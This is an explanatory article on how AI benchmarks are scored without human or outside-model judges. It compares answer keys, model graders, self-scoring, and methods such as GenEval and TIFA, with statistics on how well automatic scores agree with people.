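# Benchmarks without outside judges: what automated scores measure, what they miss, and when they follow human judgement

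## What is a benchmark without an outside judge?

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems, with a rule that turns the results into a number. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress between versions. The rule needs some way to decide whether each output is good. Often an outside judge decides, either a person or a second AI model. Other benchmarks use no outside judge during scoring. They compare answers with a stored key, run programs against tests, or have the model being tested answer questions about its own output. This kind of scoring is self-contained, although researchers disagree about what counts as a judge.

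A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Its output is hard to score automatically because there is no single correct picture of, say, a red cup on a wooden table to compare it with. A common workaround is to ask a model that can interpret images questions about the picture, such as "What colour is the cup?", and use the share of right answers as a proxy for the quality of the image.

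### Items, outputs and a scoring rule

An item is one question or problem. The output is whatever the model produces, such as a number, a paragraph, a program or a picture. The scoring rule gives each output a mark, most simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the average of those marks is the model's accuracy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, also uses the term "phenomenon" for the ability the benchmark's makers want to measure. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the items are the word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match between the model's answer and the stored one.

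A model's score on questions such as how many apples remain in a basket is a proxy metric, a quantity that people measure because it is easier to measure than the one they care about. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon of interest. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented evidence of construct validity.

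### Six ways to score an output

Human rating is the oldest method and still the reference point for the others. Raters either grade each output on a scale or choose the better of two. In *WeGenBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the second method to check their own metrics, with human experts comparing two images from different models for each of 2,000 prompts. Human rating is slow and expensive, so people look for substitutes.

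A model grader is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, doing the rater's job. For example, the instructions in *UniCorn* (2026), a paper on image models that improve themselves, tell the grader to act as a strict evaluation assistant and supply an image prompt, a question, an answer and a reference answer. The grader must return "yes" only if the prompt clearly supports the answer, and "no" for refusals and hedging. Although the grader is given a reference answer, this is a model grader and not an answer key, because a language model makes the decision.

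When a benchmark has an answer key, a fixed rule compares each answer with the key. For multiple choice, the rule checks whether the letters match. For short written answers, it usually standardises the text first. *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), for example, normalises letter case, strips punctuation and matches numbers. This method works when right answers come in few forms, but it fails for essays, where two good answers may have few words in common. Exact matching is also by far the most common method. Bean and colleagues found it in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and 40.7% used nothing else. Model graders appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. Their sample ends in 2024, and the share of model graders has probably grown since.

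Executable tests serve the same purpose for computer code. To test a sorting function, a program gives it the list 3, 1, 2 and checks that the function returns 1, 2, 3. Any function that behaves correctly on the chosen inputs passes, however its author wrote it.

A specialised vision model does one narrow visual job, such as finding and labelling the objects in a picture. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a widely used test of text-to-image models, uses a fixed object detector to check that the objects in the prompt are present in the image.

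Finally, the tested model can take part in its own scoring. This requires a unified multimodal model, which can both interpret and generate images. The model draws a picture and then does visual question answering (VQA) on it, which means answering written questions about an image. The benchmark checks the answers against an answer key. The model that answers the questions is called the reader, and when the reader also drew the picture, the result is a self-score. *UmniBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores models this way.

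### A strict and a loose sense of "self-contained"

A benchmark is self-contained in the strict sense if no human and no model other than the one being tested takes part in scoring. The loose sense also allows fixed, narrow models such as object detectors, but still excludes human ratings and grading by other general-purpose models. Answer keys, executable tests and self-scores qualify under both senses.

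Zhang and colleagues' protocol is self-contained in the strict sense. A model describes an image, redraws it from the description and answers questions about the redrawn version, with "no external judge models or human annotators" at any stage. The method in *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (2025) is self-contained only in the loose sense. It also has a model caption an image and redraw it from its own caption, but four other vision models then measure how closely the new image resembles the original. One of them is CLIP, which converts images and texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compute how similar they are.

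"Automated" is a broader term than "without an outside judge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, defines an automated evaluation as one without direct human judgement of individual items in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A benchmark that sends every answer to a model grader is automated under that definition, but the grader is still an outside judge.

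Whether a benchmark has an outside judge can depend on the definition, as a comparison table in the UmniBench paper shows. Liu and colleagues list ten benchmarks and mark which ones require no third-party review. They give GenEval a cross, meaning that it does require such review. This is right under the strict definition, because GenEval's detector is a separate model. It is wrong under the loose one, because GenEval needs no human or general-purpose grader, and its creators, Ghosh and colleagues, call it "automated".

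The same column has a tick for ReasonPix2Pix, an image-editing dataset, and that tick is harder to defend. Jin, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *ReasonPix2Pix*, scored edited images by their pixel distance from a stored target image and by their similarity according to two vision models, CLIP and DINO. They then asked five workers to pick the best of four candidates. Liu and colleagues may have had the stored target images in mind, but it is hard to define "third party" in a way that includes an object detector and excludes CLIP and five workers.

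Other researchers support the strict reading of GenEval. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) lists the GenEval detector under the heading "Benchmark judges". In *GenEval 2*, a successor to the original test, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) write that scoring text-to-image models automatically requires a judge model.

A benchmark's category can also depend on how it is run. UmniBench is strictly self-contained when a unified model both generates and interprets the images. To test a model that can do only one of these, Liu and colleagues use other models for the missing abilities, so the score depends partly on those models. Some months earlier, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had made a similar claim in *UniEval* for a framework "without extra models, images, or annotations". Yet when they compared their metric with human opinion, they used a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B,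 to interpret the images, so that the tested models' weak image understanding would not affect the result. That comparison is evidence about the questions and the scoring formula when a competent model interprets the images, but not direct evidence about the scores models get when they interpret their own.

### The labour that remains

All these labels concern only the scoring step. Before scoring starts, people and language models still choose the questions and decide which answers count as right.

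UmniBench shows how much human work can go into building such a benchmark. Human experts proposed 13 domains, such as cooking and weather. A language model suggested concepts within each domain, and experts cut these to 15 per domain. The language model then wrote the scenes and image prompts. Next, a language model filtered the cases coarsely, using rules against questions that give away their own answers, ambiguous options and violent content. Five human experts reviewed the remaining cases. For example, they rejected one about the electromagnetic force between two stationary objects because no picture can show that force. Three cases per concept would make 585, and the finished benchmark has 533.

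The experts reviewed the cases alongside real outputs from the target models. This helps to catch questions that no image could settle, but it could also bias the test towards those models.

The UniEval items were made in a similar way. One language model wrote 2,000 cases, a second screened them, and the researchers checked the remainder by hand, which left 1,234 prompts and 4,231 questions. Zhang and colleagues took their questions and answers from four existing benchmarks to avoid new labour, so their "annotation-free" protocol relies on annotation that others had already done. Such reuse is common. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from earlier ones, 43.3% include new handcrafted items and 31.2% include items from language models.

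So a benchmark without an outside judge often still depends on a judge's earlier decisions, which are recorded in the answer key and can be reused without further judging. Any mistake in the key is reused too, and affects every model tested.

### Prompt alignment, visual quality and the chance floor

"A good image" can mean two different things. Prompt alignment is whether the image shows what the prompt asked for. Visual quality is whether the image is well formed, free of defects and pleasing, whatever the prompt said. If the prompt is "two dogs on a beach", a picture of two dogs on a beach, one of them with five legs, has good alignment but poor quality, while a superb photograph of three dogs has good quality but poor alignment.

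Researchers now tend to measure alignment with the prompt and visual quality separately. Liang and colleagues collected human judgements of each independently, so that one would not influence the other. They allowed ties for alignment, since two images can satisfy a prompt equally well, but forced a choice on aesthetic quality. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) has separate leaderboards for alignment, perceptual quality and aesthetic quality. *DynEval* (2026), however, scores alignment and quality jointly, on the grounds that images with similar content can differ substantially in visual quality. Questions that come from the prompt mostly test alignment, so a high score on them is at best indirect evidence about quality. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns more generally that the decision to automate pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can readily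 score.

A score also needs a zero point, called the chance floor, which is the score that guessing would get. With *k* equally likely options the floor is 1/*k*, so it is 50% for yes/no questions and 20% for five-option questions. A score *s* is (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) of the way from the floor *c* to a perfect score. A score of 60% is therefore a fifth of the way on yes/no questions, but half of the way on five-option questions. Li and colleagues chose five options for this reason, while the benchmarks they compare with have two.

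The real floor can be higher than 1/*k*. In UniEval the fifth option is "N/A or Unknown", for images that fail to show the thing in question. The correct answer is always one of the other four, so a guesser that never picks the fifth would score 25%. A model that gives the same answer every time can also score well if that answer is correct more often than the others. In the UmniBench results, three models with different overall scores have the same accuracy, 39.96%, on the fourth question of each case. Perhaps all three gave the same answer almost every time, in which case the floor for that question is near 40%, but a copying error in the table could also explain the match.

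### Measuring agreement with people

The usual way to check an automatic score is to collect human ratings for some of the same outputs and compare the two. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of outputs on which the score and the human rating match. This rate depends on what counts as a match. For *DynT2I-Eval*, raters chose image A, image B or a tie. Strict agreement requires an identical choice, while relaxed agreement does not count it as a disagreement when one side has a tie and the other a preference. People also disagree with one another, so Ghosh and colleagues report the agreement between annotators alongside their own agreement rate, which gives a rough idea of how high that rate could reasonably be.

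For scores on a scale, researchers mostly use correlation. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line when human ratings *x* are plotted against automatic scores *y*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. The value runs from −1 (a perfect line sloping down) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect line sloping up). Suppose people rate four images 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the automatic scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Both rank the images in the same order, but the Pearson correlation is about 0.90 rather than 1 because the last automatic score jumps.

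The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw values, so it depends only on order. For those four images it is 1. Swapping the two middle scores lowers it to 0.8. Adding a constant, such as 0.3, to every automatic score changes neither correlation, so a high correlation does not mean that a score of 80% corresponds to 80% of images being right.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits cases where people judge each output as either right or wrong. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right images score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right image scores higher in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

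Any of these correlations can describe single outputs (item level) or the average results of whole models (system level), and the two can come apart completely. In this invented example, three models produce two images each:

| Model | Human ratings | Human average | Automatic scores | Automatic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 2 | 3, 1 | 2 |
| B | 2, 4 | 3 | 4, 2 | 3 |
| C | 3, 5 | 4 | 5, 3 | 4 |

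The Pearson correlation at system level is 1. At item level it is −0.2, because within every model the image that people liked less gets the higher automatic score. Such a score would be fine for ranking these three models but useless for picking the better of two pictures. System-level figures also tend to rest on few data points. With three models, a score unrelated to quality would still rank them correctly one time in six.

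## What is gained, and what is given up, by leaving out the judge?

Leaving out the judge makes scoring cheaper and easier to repeat, and removes the judge's mistakes, but the benchmark can then test only what a rule can check. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how reliable the judge would have been, and model graders range from nearly as good as experts to no better than chance.

### Cost and repeatability

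Every use of a model grader takes money or computing time, while applying an answer key takes almost none of either. Imajo, Hirano and colleagues (2025) compared their own scoring rules with marks from GPT-4o in *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis*, but GPT-4o's fees limited them to 50 models. Grading images can take even more, because each image may need many questions. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) use about 31 questions per image in *Arena-T2I Hard*, a test of image models on long prompts from real users. When they trained image models with a grader of this kind, they typically ran 40 copies of it, each on its own GPU.

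Leaving out the judge does not always save much money. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a language model to compare free-form answers with a stored reference answer, and found that running a benchmark this way cost no more than running a multiple-choice one.

A fixed rule also gives the same output the same mark every time, but a model grader may not, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *No Free Labels*, a study of how well model graders recognise correct answers, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) therefore took the majority of five verdicts on each item. When the grader had to choose between two answers, they showed it the pair in both orders and counted a tie if its choice changed.

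The company that runs a closed grader can also change or withdraw it, and after that nobody can score a new model on quite the same scale. *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) lists the continued availability of paid models among the threats to the validity of its results, although in that paper they were the models under test. An open-weight grader avoids this problem, because anyone can keep a copy.

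### The grader's own mistakes

Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, which took about an hour per question. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, MT-Bench, and collected answers to all 200 from six models. Three people then marked each of the 1,200 answers, and the researchers dropped the 14% that had no clear verdict.

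They measured agreement between graders and experts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement rate for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement rate and *p*ₑ is the rate that chance alone would produce, given how often each side gives each verdict. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. These are the results for GPT-4o when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair:

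| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without an expert's reference answer, GPT-4o graded well only on questions that it could answer correctly. On the others, using its own answer as the reference made its grading worse, presumably because it then marked other models against its own mistake. Phi 4, a smaller model, graded no better than chance (−0.08) on the questions it had answered wrongly, but reached 0.75 with an expert's reference.

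These graders date from 2024, and current models could answer more of the questions. The problem probably remains for harder questions, because benchmark makers look for questions that the best models still get wrong, and a grader without a reference answer is least reliable on those.

Reference answers can be wrong too. GPT-4 wrote the 40 reference answers for MT-Bench, and 15 of them were incorrect or had faulty reasoning. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa across five graders was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with one that people had deliberately falsified. Unlike a fixed rule, model graders sometimes noticed that a reference was wrong and still marked the answer correctly.

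Graders also have biases that have little to do with how hard the question is. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) list three from earlier research in *CoEval*: preferences for the first answer, for longer answers, and for answers from the grader's own model family. Krumdick and colleagues found signs of the last bias, as graders accepted wrong answers more often if they had written them.

With images, graders commonly say yes too often. Ban and colleagues checked their graders on 100 images, using 1,810 questions that a human annotator had labelled. Gemini 3 Flash matched the annotator on 93.0% of them and Qwen3.5-27B on 91.9%. The right answer was "yes" for 70% of the questions, so a grader that always said yes would score about 70%. Gemini's 93.0% is roughly three quarters of the way from there to a perfect score.

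The weaker Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes about 11 percentage points more often than the annotator. It recognised 99% of the things that were there, but it also answered yes for about half of the things that were missing. This shrinks the differences between models' scores. If one image model fulfils 90% of the requests and another 60%, a grader with those error rates would give them about 94% and 80%, leaving less than half of the gap. Having each image model answer the questions about its own pictures would not remove this kind of error, because each model's score would then depend on its own tendency to answer yes.

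The choice of grader can also change a score more than the choice of model does. *UEval* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) asks models for answers that combine text and images, and has a grader check each answer against a list of criteria. Li, Yin and colleagues gave the same GPT-5-Thinking answers to six graders. On questions about the architecture of landmarks, the scores ranged only from 80.0 to 85.5, but on step-by-step guides to technology they ranged from 45.4 to 74.3. Averaged over all eight tasks, the strictest grader gave about 57 and the most lenient about 73, whereas the top three models on the leaderboard are only 1.2 points apart. A UEval score therefore means little unless the grader is named. This does not prove that another grader would reorder the models, because only one model's answers were regraded. The strictest grader on every task was GPT-5-Thinking itself, so not every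 grader favours its own answers.

### What graders do well

Some model graders agree with people closely enough to be useful, and they can score tasks that have no answer key. In the UEval study, people and the main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed on about 90% of the criteria, and their scores for individual questions had a Pearson correlation of 0.88. That check covered a tenth of the answers from one model.

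Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Pictures*, ran a broader check. Their benchmark shows a model one or more pictures that contain a puzzle, such as a pattern with a missing piece, and the model must draw the answer. Some items have a single right answer. Others, such as continuing a scene or matching a style, have many, so no key could list them all. The grader gives marks from 0 to 5 for visual quality (VQ), structural alignment (SA) and correct reasoning (RC), which combine as follows:

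$$\text{Score} = 0.15\,\text{VQ} + 0.20\,\text{SA} + 0.65\,\text{RC}$$

Twelve annotators used the same scheme on 500 items, with outputs from all nine models, without seeing which model had made each image. Their scores correlated with the grader's (Pearson 0.766, Spearman 0.711). A second grader from another company did about as well (0.791 and 0.700). The main grader ranked the nine models exactly as the annotators did. The second grader's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.833 with the annotators', so it reversed three of the 36 pairs of models if there were no ties.

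Automatic measures of similarity to a stored correct image did much worse on the same task. VBVR-Wan2.2, a video model, scored highest of the nine models on two of these measures, DINO and CLIP. The grader gave it 21.6 out of 100, compared with 64.6 for Gemini 3 Pro. The video model's final frames looked much like the right answer but usually showed a wrong solution to the puzzle.

Using several graders is another way to limit grading mistakes. In CoEval, Apartsin and Aperstein combine graders from different companies and give less weight to any grader that disagrees with the rest. On tasks with known answers, the scores had a correlation of 0.86 with correctness. In their tests, the mix of graders mattered more than the number, and adding graders that agreed poorly with the others could make the result less reliable. The weighting cannot detect a mistake that most of the graders share.

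### Multiple choice in place of free answers

Benchmark makers often turn open questions into multiple choice so that they don't need a grader. Chandak and colleagues argue that this changes the task. With an open question, the model has to produce a correct answer, and there are often very many of these. With multiple choice, it only has to tell the one correct answer it is shown from several wrong ones.

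A model can learn to pick the correct option in a multiple-choice test without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to do this. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options, it was right 39% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring the total to ten, it scored 41%, against 10% for guessing. On MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test about images, it scored 51% without seeing the image or the question. These figures measure how well the answer can be predicted from the options alone. They don't measure how much any particular score is inflated, because a model that sees the question need not use such clues.

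Chandak and colleagues also tested whether a model that picks the right option can solve the problem itself. They used hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, because a program can reliably check free-form answers to them. They measured agreement with that program by Scott's pi, a statistic closely related to Cohen's kappa. On answers from the model Qwen2.5-7B, multiple-choice scoring reached only 0.26, and in 85% of its errors the model had picked the right option but could not produce the answer. DeepSeek V3, a large model grading without a reference answer, reached 0.72. A model with just 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it only had to compare the answer with a reference.

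Later studies found gaps of a similar kind:

- *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) reports results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with and without the options. Average accuracy across 11 models fell from 66% to 51% without them, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. In a larger group of 18 models, every model failed 10 of 79 questions in the open version, and almost no question defeated all of them in the multiple-choice version.
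- *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) covers 850 pairs of questions about one day's news. Accuracy was 11 to 22 percentage points lower for free answers, and the weakest model lost the most.
- *LongAudioSpan* (2026) covers questions about long recordings. Open answers averaged 53.8 out of 100 when the model had also chosen the right option, and 34.1 when it had not. The AUROC was 0.65, so the multiple-choice result was a poor guide to the quality of the open answer.

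In all three studies, model graders marked the free answers, so some of each gap could come from graders rejecting good answers. But three graders marked the news answers independently, and the gap for any one model varied by at most 4% across graders.

Multiple choice sometimes makes a model look worse than open answers do. In the audio study, 6% of answer pairs were right only in the open version, compared with 19% that were right only in multiple choice. For one recording, all five models gave the right summary in their own words, but four then chose a more dramatic wrong option.

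The evidence is mixed on whether multiple choice ranks models incorrectly. Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank when they had to write their own answers. In the news study, the six models stayed in the same order whichever grader marked the answers. But that study tested only six models on a single day's questions, and a ranking is more likely to hold when the models are far apart. Multiple choice therefore seems safer for telling strong models from weak ones than for separating models of similar ability or estimating how often a model will be right in ordinary use.

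### Right answers in an unexpected form

Exact matching against an answer key rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the key. In mathematics, a program can often avoid this by checking whether two answers are equal, as 1/2 and 0.5 are, but ordinary language allows too many paraphrases for such a check.

Measures of word overlap are less strict, but they can give high scores to wrong answers. Karia and colleagues give an example with BLEU, which counts shared runs of words. When they changed "raining today" to "not raining today" in a sentence about the weather, the new sentence still scored 0.74 out of 1, although it contradicted the original. Krumdick and colleagues also tested overlap measures on their long financial answers. Every model grader given an expert's reference did better than the overlap measures, but some graders without a reference did not.

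Matching answers to a reference is not always the best method either. A question that asks for any network of points containing a loop has endless right answers, and a program can check for a loop more easily than it can compare the answer with one stored network. Tests for computer code use the same idea.

### Two attempts to widen the scope

AutoEval, the benchmark by Karia and colleagues, keeps exact checking but applies it to a task that involves ordinary language. It works in four steps:

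1. A program builds a random logical formula from a set of grammar rules, for example "A and B and A", where A means "it is raining today" and B means "it was sunny yesterday".
2. The tested model translates the formula into English, perhaps as "It was sunny yesterday and it is raining today".
3. The same model, with no memory of the formula, translates the English back into logic, perhaps as "A and B".
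4. A theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, decides whether the two formulas mean the same thing. Here they do, although they look different.

No one has to write an answer key, because the original formula serves as one. The program can produce new formulas without limit, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them, and longer formulas make the test harder. AutoEval is self-contained in the strict sense, because the prover is not an AI model.

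A model could still pass by making two mistakes that cancel out. Karia and colleagues put the probability of this at

$$(1 - p_I)(1 - p_A)\,p_H$$

where *p*_I is the probability of a correct translation into English, *p*_A is the probability of a correct translation back, and *p*_H is the probability that a wrong translation back happens to restore the original meaning. If the three are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the result is 0.4%. The last number may not be small, though, when one model does both translations. A model that always wrote "or" for "and", and always read it back the same way, would pass every time with bad English.

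AutoEval can score translation to and from logic and regular expressions (patterns for searching text), and in principle any formal language for which a program can check equivalence. No program can do this for every pair of formulas in first-order logic, but only 0.66% of the checks ran out of time. Scores also correlated at 0.7 or higher with results on several other tests of logic and code. But AutoEval does not measure whether the English is clear or pleasant to read, and it does not cover essays, advice or facts about the world.

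Imajo and colleagues went in the other direction and tried to score ordinary prose without a grader. Their benchmark has 50 questions in Japanese, such as "What is renewable energy?", each with an expected answer of about 100 characters. To prepare it, they had three large models write a million answers each to every question. They removed wrong or odd answers with hand-written rules and frequency filters, and kept 1,000 per question. The score is the average of three parts, which mostly rely on n-grams, meaning runs of *n* characters:

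- *Fluency* measures how common the answer's n-grams are in the 1,000 reference answers.
- *Truthfulness* is roughly the share of the answer's three-character runs that are not rare in the reference answers.
- *Helpfulness* is the share of required keywords that appear. An answer about superconductivity, for example, should mention temperature, resistance, zero and magnetism.

For an answer of *L* characters, up to 150, the fluency score before scaling is

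$$F = \left(1 - \frac{\max(L-100,\,0)}{50}\right)\sum_{w=1}^{10}\sum_i p_w(i)$$

where *p_w*(*i*) is the frequency, from 0 to 1, with which the answer's *i*-th run of *w* characters occurs in the reference answers. The first factor penalises answers over 100 characters and reaches zero at 150, so that a model cannot gain by writing more.

Across the 50 models, the final scores had a correlation of 0.9896 with GPT-4o's marks. This is impressive for such simple rules, but the agreement is with a model grader rather than with people, and it is for whole models, not single answers. The correlations with two other Japanese benchmarks were lower, though still above 0.7.

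The method suits short factual answers that most good writers would phrase similarly. It does not measure truth directly, so a correct answer in unusual words would lose marks. An answer that swapped the names of Japan's easternmost and westernmost points could score well, because almost all of its character runs would be familiar. Imajo and colleagues accept that the method does not yet cover tasks without definite answers, such as coming up with ideas or holding a conversation.

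The table below compares the main scoring methods. Cost means the cost of scoring one output once the questions and any references exist.

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Scope | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | High | Raters differ | Almost anything | Unclear or split verdicts |
| Model grader, no reference | Moderate | Varies with grader, prompt and run | Almost anything | Accepts wrong answers to questions it cannot solve |
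| Model grader with reference | Low to moderate | Varies, but less room for judgement | Questions with a known answer | Follows a wrong reference |
| Multiple choice with answer key | Very low | Exact | Questions with believable wrong options | Rewards recognising an answer or exploiting clues |
| Short answer with answer key | Very low | Exact | Answers with few correct forms | Rejects correct answers in other words |
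| Executable test or theorem prover | Low | Usually exact | Code and formal languages | Misses whatever the check does not cover |
| N-gram statistics and keywords | Very low | Exact | Short factual answers | Rewards familiar wording |
| Tested model answers questions about its own image | Low | Varies with the model's answers | Details that the questions mention | Overlooks faults in the image |

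## How can the answers to questions measure an image?

These scores measure an image by how well someone can do a task with it. The task may be to find a tumour in a medical scan, while for a generated picture it is to work out what the prompt asked for. If a competent reader reports that a picture shows three dogs on a beach, it probably does, and nobody has to rate it.

### Two precedents

Barrett, Myers and colleagues (2015), in *Task-based measures of image quality and their relation to radiation dose*, argue that the only rigorous way to define the quality of a medical image is by its medical purpose. On this view, an image has a quality only for a particular task, group of patients and "observer", their term for whoever or whatever does the task, which can be a radiologist, a computer program or a mathematical ideal. If the task is to detect tumours, a common measure is the observer's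 AUROC for telling scans with a tumour from scans without one. If the task is to estimate a tumour's volume, the measure can be the average squared error of the estimate.

This approach can help in choosing a radiation dose, because more radiation gives a clearer image but a higher risk of harm. In one example from *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, radiologists traced the outline of an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, on head scans with different simulated doses. The tracings changed with the dose, so the question was how low the dose could go with the image still good enough for tracing. Physical measures such as contrast may not be enough to decide this. *Benchmarking deep learning-based reconstruction methods for photoacoustic computed tomography* makes the same point about a newer kind of scan, where such measures do not always match how useful an image is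 for finding a lesion.

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, applied the idea to image generators. Their generators took a label instead of a written prompt. They replaced every training picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a generated picture that had the same label. Then they trained a classifier on the generated pictures and tested it on real photographs. The Classification Accuracy Score (CAS) is the share of real photographs that this classifier labels correctly:

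$$\text{CAS}(G) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f_G(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here *f_G* is the classifier trained on pictures from generator *G*, *x_i* is a real photograph and *y_i* is its label. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

A classifier trained on real photographs scored 73.09%. Training on pictures from BigGAN-deep, a leading generator of the time, lowered the score to 42.65%, and training on pictures from VQ-VAE-2 lowered it to 54.83%. The usual measure of realism, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. It ranked the two generators in the opposite order, with 11.78 for BigGAN-deep and 38.05 for VQ-VAE-2. Generators have since come much closer to real data on the classification task. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reports a classification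 accuracy score (CAS) of 69.24%.

Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a good CAS does not prove that a generator is good. A generator that copied its training photographs would match the score of real data. So could one that mixed perfect pictures with pure noise, because the classifier could still learn from the perfect ones. CAS also scores a whole generator, so it can't show whether a particular picture is right. Methods based on a written prompt can check a single picture, because the prompt supplies the correct answers.

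### GenEval: a detector and fixed checks

Ghosh and colleagues made the prompts for GenEval from templates, so that a program would know exactly what to look for. There are 553 prompts in six tasks:

- one object
- two different objects
- two, three or four objects of one kind
- one object in a given colour
- two objects in a given position
- two objects, each in its own colour

The stored record for the prompt "a photo of a red bicycle" lists the object, how many there should be, and its colour. The tested model generates four images for each prompt.

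An object detector called Mask2Former then marks each object it finds with a box, an outline and a confidence between 0 and 1. The program normally accepts objects above 0.3, but for counting it requires 0.9, because the detector tends to find too many doubtful objects when a picture contains several of the same kind. The counting task requires the exact number of objects. The other tasks allow extra ones, so a picture of three books and two laptops is marked correct for the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop".

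To check an object's colour, the program crops the picture to the object's box and paints everything outside its outline grey. CLIP then measures how similar the result is to descriptions of the object in ten colours, none of them grey, and the program takes the closest match as the object's colour.

Position depends on the centres of the two boxes. If object A has its centre at horizontal position *x_A* and has width *w_A*, and likewise for B, then B is to the right of A when

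$$x_B > x_A + c\,(w_A + w_B), \qquad c = 0.1$$

Two objects that are each 200 pixels wide must therefore have centres more than 40 pixels apart. The rule includes this margin because people do not see overlapping objects as left or right of each other. The rules for left, above and below have the same form.

An image gets 1 if it passes every check and 0 if it fails any. The overall score averages the images within each task and then averages the six tasks:

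$$\text{GenEval} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\prod_{k} c_{ik}$$

where *n_t* is the number of images for task *t*, and *c_ik* is 1 if image *i* passes check *k* and 0 if it does not. The program also records which check failed, so a developer can see whether a model tends to lose objects or swap their colours.

GenEval is still in use. The best model in the original tests scored 0.61, and *RAISE* (2026), a method that refines images over several rounds, reached 0.94. But GenEval's detector recognises only 80 kinds of object, so the benchmark cannot score a prompt such as "an old man reading a letter by candlelight".

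### TIFA: questions written for any prompt

Before question-based methods, the usual score for free-form prompts was CLIPScore, the similarity that CLIP computes between the prompt and the image. It doesn't show what is wrong with an image, and its scale shifts with the style. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) notes that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic image but high for pixel art.

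Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, replaced the single similarity with a set of questions. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-3, a language model, picks out the elements of the prompt. For "A photo of three dogs" these are "photo", "three" and "dogs".
2. It assigns each element to one of 12 categories, such as animal, colour or counting.
3. It writes two questions about each element. For "three", one is whether there are three dogs (yes or no), and the other is how many dogs there are (1, 2, 3 or 4).
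4. Another language model, UnifiedQA, answers the questions from the prompt alone. If its answers do not agree with GPT-3's, the program discards the question.
5. The reader looks at the picture and answers the questions that remain.

The filter in step 4 is there because GPT-3 sometimes writes poor questions. For a prompt about a wet dog on a beach next to the ocean, it twice wrote a question about what type of place this was, once with "beach" as the correct answer and once with "ocean". The filter seems to work well. Hu and colleagues had people check 1,000 question-answer pairs that had passed it, and only 7 were unreasonable.

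The score is the share of questions that the reader answers correctly:

$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i]$$

where *N* is the number of questions, *a_i* is the correct answer according to the prompt, and *â_i* is the reader's answer. The published benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, or about six per prompt. Since every question has a category, the same answers also show how well a model handles colours or counting.

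### Davidsonian Scene Graph: questions that depend on one another

Cho and colleagues found several faults in questions of this kind. Some test two things at once. If the answer to "Is there a blue motorcycle?" is no, the motorcycle could be missing or just the wrong colour. Others overlap. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?" both test for the motorcycle, so it counts twice. Readers can also contradict themselves, for example by answering that there is no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue.

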